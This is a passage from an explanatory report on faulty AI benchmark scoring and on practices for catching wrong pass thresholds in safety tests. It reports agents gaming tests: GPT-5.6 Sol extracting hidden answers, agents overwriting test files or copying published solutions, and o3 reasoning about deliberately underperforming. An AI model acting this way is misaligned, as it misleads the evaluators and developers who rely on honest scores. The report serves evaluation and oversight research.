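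Outsiders had little chance to find the errors, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems and few people can see the rest. Keeping the rest private does make it harder for models to memorise them, and memorisation was one of the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

### Earning points without the ability

The three audits mainly found scoring rules that reject good work. The 2025 study that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for agent tests, also looked for rules that accept bad work. It applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability, or could not pass even with it. Seven, including some of the same benchmarks, had scoring rules that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded.

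A clear example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its customers ask for things the company's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, recognise the problem and refuse. But the scoring rule only checks that the database has not changed, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% solved by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. An agent that printed the entire database would pass another 2%, because a few tasks only require certain words from the database to appear in the reply.

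The checklist's authors found equally large errors elsewhere.

| Benchmark | Fault in the marking | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the files containing the tests | 100% possible without doing a single job |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Random tests changed the values in the data but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 percentage points too high |
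| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for the agent tested |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A command counted as a successful attack if it appeared in a log, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |

CVE-Bench tests for a dangerous ability, so giving agents undeserved credit made them look more dangerous than they were. One of its attacks tells a database to pause under certain conditions and extracts information from the length of the delay, but an agent could get credit just by writing the word SLEEP in its request. Another fault was discovered because agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack. They were supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server but could contact the server directly, and closing this shortcut cut their success rate by 10%.

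An agent might not use a shortcut that is available to it. To find out how often agents do, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* They looked for cases where the agent took a shortcut that the benchmark left open and the scoring rule gave credit for the result. They also counted cases where the scoring rule alone caused the undeserved credit, such as full marks for an empty submission.

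In a benchmark called AutoLab, they found such problems in 24 of 36 tasks. One task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The task description identifies a published solution that uses the fewest possible comparisons. The agent reproduced that solution, showed no sign of searching for one itself, and received full marks. This was reasonable, since an engineer who needs a sorting network should look it up, but the score is no evidence that the agent can discover something new. A developer who used it to judge how well models do research could be badly misled.

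On another benchmark, Frontier Science, 331 of 494 successful answers showed similar problems, mostly because agents had found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution. Answers that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.40 for the rest.

Two-thirds is unusually high. On the other benchmarks, the researchers found problems in at most 22% of the records. They found none in five of them, though four of those five were internal test suites that outsiders cannot inspect. For another five benchmarks, they checked only records that had already seemed suspicious. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to judge the records. Compared with human judgments on 53 Frontier Science records, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones as copied.

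### Three scores for one model

Evaluators who notice that a model has cheated still have to decide how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

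| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 40% of the time, so its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the evaluators leave out the cheating attempts, it succeeds on four of seven, or 57%, and if they count them as successes, it succeeds 70% of the time. In both of these cases, its horizon is longer than 20 hours. METR had few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative ones.

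Under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a developer had set a release threshold of 40 hours, Sol would have passed under that rule and failed under the other two.

Which rule is best depends on the question. If a company wants to know whether it can trust the model's work, cheating is clearly a failure. But if a developer wants to rule out a dangerous ability, the usual rule may be too reassuring, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting every cheat as a success can overstate the model's ability, since finding a hidden answer does not show that the model could have worked it out. All three estimates also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under any of them.

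METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### How reliable are model judges?

A model judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer conversations on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and scored each with both the benchmark's own check of the final database and a model judge. When the judge assessed a conversation twice, its verdicts agreed 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations, not much above the 50% expected from random guessing.

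The judge reads the conversation, which can be polite and smooth even when it ends in a serious mistake. In one case, an agent cancelled an airline booking at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it, and the judge passed the conversation. Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least ten of those, even when it had the policy or the full transcript.

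A stronger judge passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. Eleven cases are too few to give a precise rate. A judge that misses ten of 11 could have a true miss rate as low as about 59%. Even so, this was a poor result on the errors that a safety test most needs to catch.

A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model. It checked whether the agent had changed any data in a task where it should have changed nothing. The comparison favours the rule, because the benchmark listed which tasks required a change. A company that monitors real customers usually has no such list, which is why it uses a judge.

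People who report that a judge "agrees with humans 99% of the time" may have shown very little. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which ten are harmful, and the judge marks all of them safe. It agrees with a human expert on 990 answers, or 99%, and finds none of the harmful ones. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, is:

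Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here the chance agreement is also 99%, so kappa is 0. A perfect judge would score 1.

Many researchers leave out this correction. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Some of the 26 may not have needed one, because there is no second rater when a fixed program marks the answers. Caban chose the papers by hand, partly to illustrate known problems, so 26 out of 55 is not a reliable rate for the whole field. He proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a similar scale when scores decide whether a model can be deployed, but this is not an established standard.

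### What is known about safety tests

CVE-Bench is the closest of these examples to a safety test, and its scoring rule was badly wrong. The large audits did not look at tests of refusal, dangerous knowledge or harmful answers, though other researchers may have audited such tests with less publicity. The lack of large audits does not show that these tests' scoring rules are sound, and the error rates from SWE-bench and FrontierMath do not show how often they are wrong.

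The same kinds of error can occur in safety tests, often with worse consequences. Tests of dangerous knowledge usually have an answer key, as FrontierMath does. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, and its developer will underestimate how much the model knows. Test designers have good reason to keep questions about weapons secret, but this prevents outsiders from finding the errors.

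A refusal test, like the impossible tasks in τ-bench, can be passed by a model that returns nothing, because an empty reply is never harmful. If a fault in the test program made every reply empty, the model would get a perfect safety score. The same fault would give a score of zero on a coding test, and somebody would investigate.

Some dangers may have no public scoring rule to audit. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without people. Developers may have private tests for these abilities, but only they and their chosen evaluators would be able to check the scoring.

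Judges of harmful answers are also hard to check, because well-behaved models rarely give such answers. If 1% of answers are harmful, an expert who labels 1,000 answers will find about ten harmful ones. Even if the judge catches all ten, the developer can be 95% confident only that the judge misses less than about 26% of harmful answers.

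## Which review practices catch a wrong threshold before it matters?

Eight practices can expose a wrong threshold, most before the first real test. The quickest is to test something unsafe and check whether it fails. But a test that samples the wrong population can fail the unsafe item and still pass dangerous products. Nobody appears to have compared all eight practices in a trial, and some are supported mainly by reasoning.

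### A test harness with nine hidden faults

Developers often write automatic checks for their tests, but a test can pass all its checks and still be badly wrong. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, describes a harness (a set of programs and invented credit-scoring cases) for measuring whether AI agents can help banks check their models. One version passed all 15 of its own checks despite having three faults. A later version passed all 41 despite five other faults, and a third version passed all 62 despite one more fault.

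One faulty program was supposed to compare two versions of a credit model but never ran the version under test, so every comparison passed. Another left missing and invalid answers out of the miss rate, which let an agent look better by not answering.

Design reviews found eight of the nine faults, and a review shortly before submission found the last. Ahmadi Achachlouei, the author, led the reviews with help from AI, so they were not independent. The author then recreated the nine faults in 16 faulty copies and ran the repaired checks on them. Three copies passed until the author added checks aimed at them. The checks now reject all 16, so the same faults are unlikely to return unnoticed, but this is little evidence that the checks would catch faults nobody has thought of. Hints that give away the answer in different words can still pass all 64 checks.

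### A written record for each threshold

A threshold is easier to check if the reasons for it are written next to the number. Suppose the chatbot team now sends 299 requests instead of 1,000. 299 is the smallest number that can support the team's 1% limit with 95% confidence. The team's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety need | Fewer than 1% of harmful requests get a harmful answer |
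| Source and derivation | March risk analysis, with the calculation attached |
| Unit and direction | Percentage of requests; lower is safer |
| Population and conditions | Random harmful requests in all the service's languages, in their real proportions |
| Decision rule | 299 requests; any harmful answer is a fail |
| Owner | The risk analyst |
| Changes that reopen it | New language, new scoring program, new tools for the model |

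A reader can use the record to compare the test plan with its source, which can expose a wrong number, a wrong unit or a reversed direction. If the risk analysis is wrong, the record will contain the same mistake.

A medical case shows why the unit belongs in the record. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* describes a laboratory that got a wrong result for a patient because a unit conversion had failed. Its routine controls and comparisons with other laboratories looked normal, and staff took a week to recognise that the result might be wrong. If the unit had been recorded at each step, they could have compared the record with the machine's settings.

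*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a fuller record for AI systems. The record lists the exact model, prompts, tools and permissions that testers used, along with an owner, a review date and the parts of the system the evidence depends on. A major change to a critical part cancels the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a patch requires only that someone confirm the evidence still holds. If the record lists no such parts, any change larger than a patch requires a new test, so leaving the field blank does not avoid retesting.

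Srivastava also requires the team to set the threshold before testing, and to accept a result only if its upper confidence bound is at or below the threshold. That would prevent the team from comparing the observed rate itself with the threshold. Srivastava doesn't model the combined effect of many small patches, which could change a system a great deal, and advises organisations to set their own limit on them. Nobody has tested whether the scheme improves decisions.

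A record like the one above may take an hour to write while the reasons are fresh. Without one, someone may have to reconstruct those reasons years later, as nuclear plant operators did.

### Deriving the limit again

In an independent check, a colleague works out her own threshold from the safety need and the original data, and writes it down before comparing it with the existing one.

Suppose the chatbot's risk analysis assumed 1,000 harmful requests a day and tolerated ten harmful answers, which gives a limit of 1%. If the colleague looks up current traffic and finds 4,000 harmful requests a day, she will get 0.25%. Both calculations are correct, but the difference shows that the 1% limit is out of date.

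Having a colleague derive the threshold again is a good way to find wrong numbers and wrong statistical rules. It can also reveal that the test measures the wrong quantity or population, provided she starts from the harm and chooses both herself. If she starts from the instruction "calculate the limit for this test", she will accept her predecessor's quantity and population. She will also repeat any mistake in the data they share. If managers told both people to tolerate ten harmful answers a day, she will not discover that ten is too many.

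No study has tested this practice on pass thresholds. The nearest evidence is the trial where nurses found more errors with independent double checks than with single checks, but still missed over a fifth. The reanalysis of the chlorpyrifos study is one case where a similar approach worked.

Checking a limit mainly takes expert time, from a few hours for a simple limit to weeks for one that depends on a long safety analysis. A rough estimate takes much less time and can still be useful. A colleague who spends half an hour and concludes that the limit should be "about 1%" will notice a 10% limit in the plan.

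### Samples with a known answer

Running a known-bad sample tests the whole procedure, including the scoring rule and the program that applies the limit. If the sample passes, the team still has to find out which part is wrong.

To expose a wrong threshold, a sample must be bad enough to fail the correct test but not so bad that it fails the wrong one too. If the limit should be 1% and the plan says 10%, a model with a 50% harm rate will fail either way, so testing it won't expose the error. Testers also need samples just above and just below the correct limit. Real models' results near the limit are hard to interpret because they vary by chance. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the scoring program prepared sets of answers that contain exactly zero, one or two harmful ones.

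The credit-scoring harness shows why test inputs near a limit are useful. An earlier test plan passed a version of the credit model that rounded numbers differently. The same version fails on seven of the 40 inputs in the current plan, which include values exactly at the model's cut-off points and right beside them.

A *do-nothing baseline* is a program that makes no real attempt at the task, such as one that returns empty replies or always gives the same answer. If it scores well on a test of competence, the test is too easy to pass. Ahmadi Achachlouei tried a slightly more active version, a script that only repeated the problems the bank's ordinary tests had already reported. Simple scoring credited it with four of six cases, the same score as three other deliberately flawed scripts. An agent that returned empty replies did similarly well on part of τ-bench.

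Empty replies also pass a test for harmful answers, so the team needs to add ordinary questions that a working model can answer. If the model fails those, it may have passed the safety test only because it wasn't working.

Medical laboratories run control samples with known values every day, but these can miss errors in patients' results. In November 2017, staff at one laboratory noticed that several patients' results for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, matched neither their symptoms nor their earlier results. According to *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, someone had accidentally switched to a new batch of reagent that day without checking it, and the control samples had still given acceptable results.

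Control samples are often manufactured, and may react to a new batch of reagent differently from patients' blood. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2011) examined this problem using records of 661 reagent changes. The creatinine report cites a finding that these mismatches happen often enough to make control samples unsuitable for checking a new batch.

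A model trained to be harmful may give blatantly harmful answers that any scoring rule would catch, while a real model may fail in subtler ways. It is therefore better to check a threshold against several known-bad models with different faults than against one.

Running a known-bad sample costs about as much as one ordinary test, and prepared answers cost almost nothing. Tests for dangerous abilities cost more because the developer has to keep and guard a dangerous model.

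### Faults planted on purpose

Using the 16 faulty copies of the credit-scoring harness is an example of *mutation testing*, a technique from software engineering. Engineers make several copies of a program, put one small fault in each and run their tests on them. If the tests pass on a faulty copy, they cannot detect that fault.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, examined the tests for his own program, which checks whether files of evidence about AI agents support the results stated in them. The program had 112 statements that could reject a file. Hill deleted them one at a time and ran all his tests after each deletion. For 75 of the statements, about two-thirds, every test still passed, so the tests would not have detected the deletion.

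Hill already had 16 known-bad samples, files he had falsified to prove that the program could reject them. By themselves, these samples detected only 10 of the 112 deletions, and they could not have detected more than 16. A program that can reject something for many reasons needs a bad sample for each reason.

He then fixed four faults he had found by hand and added tests for them. His tests still detected the deletion of only 37 of the original 112 statements. Next he wrote tests for the rejecting statements themselves, and these detected 112 of 119 deletions in the slightly larger program. Some of that gain was inevitable because he wrote the tests to catch those deletions, and he did not put equal effort into the two rounds. But the first result gives a team that has fixed the one wrong threshold it found good reason not to assume the rest are sound.

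The mutation score eventually reached 100%, but an outside engineer still got a false pass from that version. The program lacked the statement that should have rejected the file, so mutation testing had nothing to delete. Mutation testing can reveal an untested safeguard but not a missing one. Hill's figures also come only from his own measurements of one of his own programs.

A team can also plant errors in documents, for example by changing 1% to 10% in a copy of a test plan, sending the copy through the usual review and seeing whether anyone objects. This measures how well the reviewers catch errors but doesn't show whether the team's real thresholds are right. Someone outside the review must keep a list of the planted errors and withdraw the copy afterwards, or the exercise could introduce a real error. Reviewers may also resent such exercises if nobody has told them they take place.

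Checking software tests with planted faults mainly takes computer time, because the tests have to run once for each fault. If one run takes ten minutes, 112 faults take about 19 hours. A safety test that needs human experts to mark the answers is too expensive to repeat that often, so a team would plant faults in a small set of stored answers instead.

### Passes that could not have been fails

A *vacuous pass* is a pass from a test that never examined what it was supposed to. Hardware engineers have studied this problem since the 1990s. They use programs called model checkers to find out whether a chip design always obeys a rule, such as "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement". If the simulated surroundings never send a request, the design cannot break the rule, so the checker reports a pass.

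Beer and colleagues at IBM found that about 20% of rules passed trivially when engineers first checked a new design. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Hill, that a trivial pass "always points to a real problem" in the design, the rule or the simulated environment.

They also devised an automatic check for vacuous passes. A pass is vacuous in one part of a rule if the design would still obey the rule whatever replaced that part. In the example, an engineer can replace "receives an acknowledgement" with "receives no acknowledgement". If the design still passes, the acknowledgements had no effect on the result. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the same idea as looking for rules that engineers can make stricter without causing a failure.

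In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later disputed the word "always". They point out that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that the check takes a long time under some definitions, so an engineer may wait for results that turn out not to matter. The 20% figure comes from one company's experience with chip designs, so it is not an estimate for safety tests in general.

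Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that nothing similar exists for the ordinary test programs that control AI agents. A team has to check by hand, first counting the items the test examined. It can then reverse the expected answer and run the test again. If the chatbot refuses all 299 requests and the team changes the rule to count refusals as harmful, the result should change from no harmful answers to 299. If it doesn't change, the program is not using the answers.

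These checks take minutes, and the faults they find can be very simple. Hill describes a command meant to confirm that a set of tests had passed. It searched the output for the word "Tests", which appeared whether they passed or failed. During his study, his measuring tools reported success seven times when they had measured nothing, and one of them gave a perfect score. He had built four of those tools to detect this kind of fault.

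A vacuity check will not catch a limit that is merely too lenient. A test with a 10% limit, for example, can still fail a model that is bad enough, so its passes are not vacuous.

### A second way of measuring

Measuring the same item with two methods that have different weaknesses can expose a faulty instrument, scoring rule or reference standard. The methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, and if their results disagree, at least one is wrong. Repeating the first method would not expose the fault.

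Doctors measure the hormone IGF-I to check whether a patient produces too much or too little growth hormone. *Beyond the method change in clinical practice* reports that a hospital laboratory changed to a different machine for this test and used the manufacturers' limits for the normal range. With the new machine, 35.5% of results were above the normal range, compared with 16.5% with the old one. The shares should have been similar, because each method should have had limits suited to its own readings. The hospital noticed more consultations and follow-up tests, and went back to the old machine.

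The laboratory never found out why the two methods disagreed. Such a disagreement shows that something is wrong, but finding out which method is at fault can take much longer than comparing them.

The second method must also be independent of the first. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes two recalls of a test that Australian laboratories used to measure the antibiotic gentamicin. The test's results were first 15–20% too high. Six months after a revised version came into use, it was recalled too, because a wrong adjustment factor had made the results 20% too low. Laboratories that all use the same reagent and the same factor will agree with each other, so comparing their results would not catch this kind of error.

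In one version of the credit-scoring harness, the program under test reused code from the program meant to check it. The author separated them, but the same person wrote both from the same specification, so a misunderstanding of it could still cause the same error in both.

In AI testing, the second method could be a different judge model, a fixed rule or a human expert. None of them catches a wrong limit, because both sets of results are compared with the same limit. The team should also decide beforehand how large a disagreement will stop the release, so that nobody can explain it away as Hubble's makers did.

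A second method can double the measurement work if the team uses it on every item. A sample is usually enough, as long as it includes items that passed.

### Watching the whole distribution

A count of passes leaves out most of what a test measured. Testers can learn more by plotting the measured values, failure rates and each group's results over time. Immensa's low share of positive results was visible this way for weeks, but nobody acted on it.

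A measurement error at two large hospitals in the United States lasted much longer, apparently several years. *Could your laboratory catch this error?* (Westgard, 2013) describes a paper about the Mayo Clinic and the University of Virginia Medical Center, which had similar problems with the same test method. Mayo estimated that a laboratory testing 1,000 patients a month might be giving 50 of them false-positive results.

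Both hospitals ran a standard check on new batches of reagent, comparing them with the old batches on a few patients' samples. Westgard reports that this check could not detect the problem, and that the researchers thought it would have needed hundreds of samples to do so. For example, if a new batch pushes 5% of patients over the limit, a comparison of 20 samples will include one such patient on average, and none 36% of the time.

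In *The Path to Better Growth Hormone Measurement*, Blum explains that Mayo Clinic noticed a problem with its IGF-I tests when some patients had high results but no other signs of excess growth hormone. Staff traced the results to differences between batches of reagent, and the clinic later switched to mass spectrometry.

Testers might have found the error sooner from the monthly results. Suppose about 100 of 1,000 results are normally above the limit each month, typically varying at random by about ten either way. A sudden rise to 150 would be obvious, but the same rise spread evenly over two years would add only about two results a month, too few to notice when comparing one month with the last. Testers therefore need to compare each month with a fixed starting point.

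The Mayo error produced false alarms. If the results had drifted the other way, patients with a disorder would have received normal results, and the error might have lasted longer.

A change in the results can come from the test or from the people being tested. To tell which, according to Blum, Martin Bidlingmaier, who runs a hormone laboratory in Munich, recommends that laboratories freeze many small portions of the same pooled blood serum and measure one every day. The serum stays the same, so any lasting change must come from the measurement. An AI developer can do the same with a fixed set of stored answers, scoring them again whenever the judge or scoring program changes.

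Checking actual values can also reveal an error before it changes any decision. In one of Ahmadi Achachlouei's invented credit cases, a rule put customers exactly on a cut-off point in the wrong band, which lowered their estimated chance of default by 4.6 percentage points. The bank would have refused them either way, so comparing only the decisions would have missed the mistake.

Monitoring takes little extra work because the results already exist, but it produces false alarms. A team that watches 20 charts, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, can expect about ten false alarms a year. Monitoring can also miss a limit that was wrong from the start, because the charts may be steady. To find it, someone needs outside evidence that the results should be different, such as how often similar products fail elsewhere.

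### Reading the logs of passed runs

Testing software can record every instruction an AI agent receives, every action it takes and often its written reasoning. People usually read these logs to find out why an agent failed, but a false pass can appear only in the logs of passing runs.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of faults that appeared only in logs. Some agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. In another log, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. If a model did this on a test for a dangerous ability, it would wrongly pass, and its score would look the same as that of a model without the ability.

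The same researchers examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, using logs from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often, and asked model judges whether the marking was correct. Then they checked every task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had stored answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the marking.

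Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Most of that rise came from the total number of tasks falling from 50 to 25, since the agents reliably solved about ten tasks on average both before and after the change. The conclusion that the benchmark had hidden half of the agents' ability therefore depends on the 25 removed tasks being faulty rather than just hard. The manual check supports this, and another research group had independently found many of the same problems.

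Because the search started with failures, it mainly found false fails. The researchers also looked at 13 of the remaining tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their scores were similar. A company that chose between them by score alone could have picked the one more likely to give improper refunds.

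Log analysis can be expensive, since one run may fill a million tokens (words or parts of words), and a developer could spend that money on more tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a judge needs to read each log only a few times, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs. They also argue that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. But on a similar benchmark, a judge missed at least 10 of 11 forbidden changes. People therefore need to check the judge's verdicts, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend.

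Even a small sample of the answers marked safe is worth reading. If 3% of them are harmful, an expert who reads 100 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer. If only 0.3% are harmful, the chance is 26%. Reading answers will not reveal a wrong threshold, because every answer can be marked correctly while the threshold allows too many harmful ones.

### Three planted errors in one release test

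This hypothetical example shows how the practices work together. The chatbot team uses the test in the record above, in which a filter marks refusals as safe and a judge scores every other answer. Someone then plants three errors in the plan.

The first is a *wrong direction*. The team has replaced a judge that gave high scores to safe answers with one that gives high scores to dangerous ones, but the plan still counts only low scores as harmful. The results look normal because the model refuses most requests and refusals never reach the judge.

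The second is the *wrong statistical rule* discussed earlier, which allows two harmful answers out of 299.

The third is a *wrong population*. All the test requests are in English, but 30% of the harmful requests the service receives are in other languages.

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of harmful requests in English and 5% of those in other languages. Its overall harm rate is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5%, or 1.57%, so it should fail. The table assumes that every answer it gives instead of refusing is dangerous.

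| Errors still in the plan | Chance that the unsafe model passes |
|---|---|
| All three | 100% |
| Statistical rule and population | 99.6% |
| Population only | 74% |
| None | 0.9% |

A team that finds two of the three errors has done good work and will still probably release the model.

A threshold applied in the wrong direction is the easiest error to find. Testing a known-bad model that answers every request dangerously will expose it, because the model will pass with no harmful answers recorded. The team would also find the error by planting one dangerous answer, rescoring its stored answers or reading a few answers that the judge marked as safe. The written record should lead the team to recheck the threshold when the judge changes, if someone is watching for that. Deriving the 1% limit again may not help, because that number is correct.

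The known-bad model does not reveal the wrong statistical rule, because once the direction is right, it fails under both rules. Even a model with a harm rate of 2% fails 94% of the time under the wrong rule. A prepared set with exactly one harmful answer can reveal the error, because it should fail but passes. However, the tester must work out the expected result from the safety need. If she takes it from the plan, she will think the pass is correct. A colleague who derives the rule independently will find that a test of 299 requests can allow no harmful answers. Reading logs and using a second judge will not help, because every answer is already marked correctly.

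All of these checks can miss a test run on the wrong population. A known-bad model that is harmful in every language will fail in English, so the test will seem to work. To expose the error, the team would need a model that is harmful only in other languages, and anyone who thought of that would already suspect the problem. A better method is to count the requests in each language. The claim that the model refuses harmful requests in Portuguese passed without a single Portuguese request, which is the kind of vacuous pass Beer and colleagues described. A reviewer could also notice that everything in the logs is in English, or compare the plan with the population in the written record. Monitoring real conversations would also reveal the error, but only after release.

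The team should repeat the checks after each correction, because one error can hide another. If the threshold comparison runs in the wrong direction, a prepared set with one harmful answer passes for that reason, and the team cannot see that the statistical rule is also wrong.

The next table extends this reasoning to other kinds of error. It rates how likely each practice is to find an error if a competent team uses it alone. The ratings are judgements, not measured rates.

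| Practice | Number or unit | Direction | Statistical rule | Population or conditions | Quantity or scoring rule | Reference standard | Out-of-date limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written record | Likely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| New derivation | Likely | Sometimes | Likely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Samples with a known answer | Likely | Likely | Sometimes | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
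| Planted faults | Sometimes | Likely | Sometimes | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Check for vacuous passes | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Sometimes | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Second measuring method | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unlikely | Sometimes | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Distribution of results | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
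| Logs of passed runs | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Sometimes | Unlikely |

If a team can adopt only three practices, it has a good chance of catching the first five kinds of error by deriving the limit again, testing samples with a known answer and reading passed runs. Finding a wrong reference standard usually takes a second measuring method. A written record is the best protection against an outdated limit, because the team can use it to see which changes should prompt a review.
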